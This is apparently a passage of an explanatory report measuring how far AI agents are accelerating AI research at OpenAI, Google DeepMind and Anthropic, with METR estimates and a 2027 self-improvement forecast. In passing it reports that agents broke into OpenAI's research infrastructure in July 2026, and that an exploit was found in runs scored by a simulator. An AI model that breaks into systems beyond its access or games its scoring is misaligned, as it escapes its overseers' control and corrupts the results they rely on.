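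Both papers argue that research on system performance suits this method because a simulator or a real system can score each candidate. That is a good reason to expect gains, but the score still needs checking. For example, Oved and colleagues later found an exploit in their own runs on transaction scheduling.

### How much work OpenAI's agents finish

These gains all concern single programs with a clear score. To find out whether whole research programmes have sped up, OpenAI measured how its own researchers use agents. It published two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The view inside OpenAI" (September) and "The jagged frontier" (November). The table combines figures from the September report with the March and October figures in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

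| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours that agents completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents, at list prices | over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
| Eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 |

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

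The rise from 23% to 46% reflects both the agents' improvement and changes in which tasks researchers chose to give them during the year. The researchers may have learned which tasks agents can do.

A success rate of 46% also saves less time than it may seem to. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch, the average time per task is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, which is about 1.4 times as fast. If such tasks make up half of the researcher's work, the whole job goes about 1.2 times as fast. The speedup would be larger if the researcher could reuse partly finished work, and smaller if the check missed errors.

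The researchers themselves put the value higher. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. This implies a belief that 60% of the team with agents could do at least as much as the whole team without them, which would make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive. But these answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade. In interviews, some researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop".

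More activity hasn't clearly led to more experiments. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) reads OpenAI's November charts as showing that agent use had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code had followed a similar trend, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

A shortage of computing power could explain this. OpenAI's September report calls compute a limiting factor that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. When all the chips are in use, writing experiments faster only makes the queue longer. Agents can still help by finding bugs before a run starts or choosing better experiments, but a count of experiments doesn't measure these benefits.

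### A statement from Google DeepMind

In an interview published on 29 November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the News International article that reports his remarks, also links this self-improvement to a faster release schedule.

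His remark doesn't show how much faster the laboratory's research became, if at all. AI could contribute a great deal to each new model while other parts of the work become harder, leaving the overall rate unchanged. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a faster pace comes from outside evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and about 15 staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR based its main calculation on Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

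The index grew 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

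*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and that they tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the figure for all developers gives 1.3.

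The shape of the trend is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and found that the points fit well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Such a jump would count towards METR's average but wouldn't repeat every year. Growth still speeds up in this alternative, which is one reader's fit to a few points.

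Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's own view was close to METR's. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public August report, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

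### A forecast for 2027

Some observers expect the acceleration to continue. In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets METR's report as putting progress several months ahead of that scenario. He writes that, by a simple extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

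The best argument against the forecast is that the measured speed-up may come from the parts of research that are easiest to automate. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 42% of the work instant and left the other 58% unchanged, a research programme would run 1.7 times as fast. Any further speed-up would have to come from the remaining 58%, and a fivefold speed-up would require AI to make 80% of all the work instant.

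The remaining work probably includes what agents did badly in the tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis's team, such as inventing methods and deciding which experiments would be convincing. METR's estimate mostly measures progress on well-defined tasks with clear answers, so it gives little information about this work.

However, the share of research work that AI can take over is growing. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's own assessment, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. At OpenAI, interviewees said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the coding agent Codex helped produce key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2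 Astra.

The disagreement depends on whether AI can take over choosing research directions as quickly as it took over coding. If it can, the 58% will shrink and the forecast may prove right. The available measurements show that research at one company has probably accelerated, but not that the hardest parts will also speed up within a year.

### Parallel search is only one part of these figures

None of these estimates separates parallel search from other uses of AI. OpenAI's September report sorts its agents' output by type of work. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and run monitoring have also grown, while high-level planning remains a tiny share.

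Some of the time saved comes from shorter waits. OpenAI's teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them, apparently because agents now solve many of these problems. A researcher who would have waited a day for the next session can now continue within minutes. This directly shortens the critical path and requires only one agent that gives a good answer.

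More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. This is the closest figure to a measure of parallel work, but the four agents may be working on unrelated tasks, or one may have started the other three as helpers. They are doing the kind of search that AlphaEvolve or best-of-n performs only if they make competing attempts at the same problem.

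A company could isolate the effect of parallel search by randomly assigning teams to make either one attempt per problem or many, with the same models and computing budget. It could compare how long each team took to reach a valid result. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and METR haven't reported such an experiment. METR's comparison of two periods doesn't isolate this effect, because models, tools and staff also changed between the periods.

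### What still happens one step at a time

A large training run is the clearest example of serial work. Suppose a new model takes six months, with two for experiments, three for the main training run and one for safety tests and the release decision. If parallel agents make the experiments ten times as fast, those two months shrink to about six days. The whole project still takes more than four months, so it is only 1.4 times as fast. A kernel improvement like AlphaEvolve's would shorten the training run by about one day.

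Companies can overlap some of this work by starting experiments for the next model while the current one trains. Experiments that need the current model have to wait until it is trained. Researchers also have to wait when they can only judge an idea at full scale, as with the weak-to-strong method that worked in Anthropic's small experiment but gave no clear gain on a much larger model.

Checking also takes time. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and that it made more corrections later that month. Computer-checked proofs avoid much of this work, but most results in AI research have no equivalent check.

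People also decide when work may continue. OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. On 20 July 2026, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had broken into its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

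In August, early evidence that the Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Over the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed. Researchers moved other work onto the freed GPUs, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Total computing hardly changed, but much of the work on the newest models had to wait for people to approve safer conditions.
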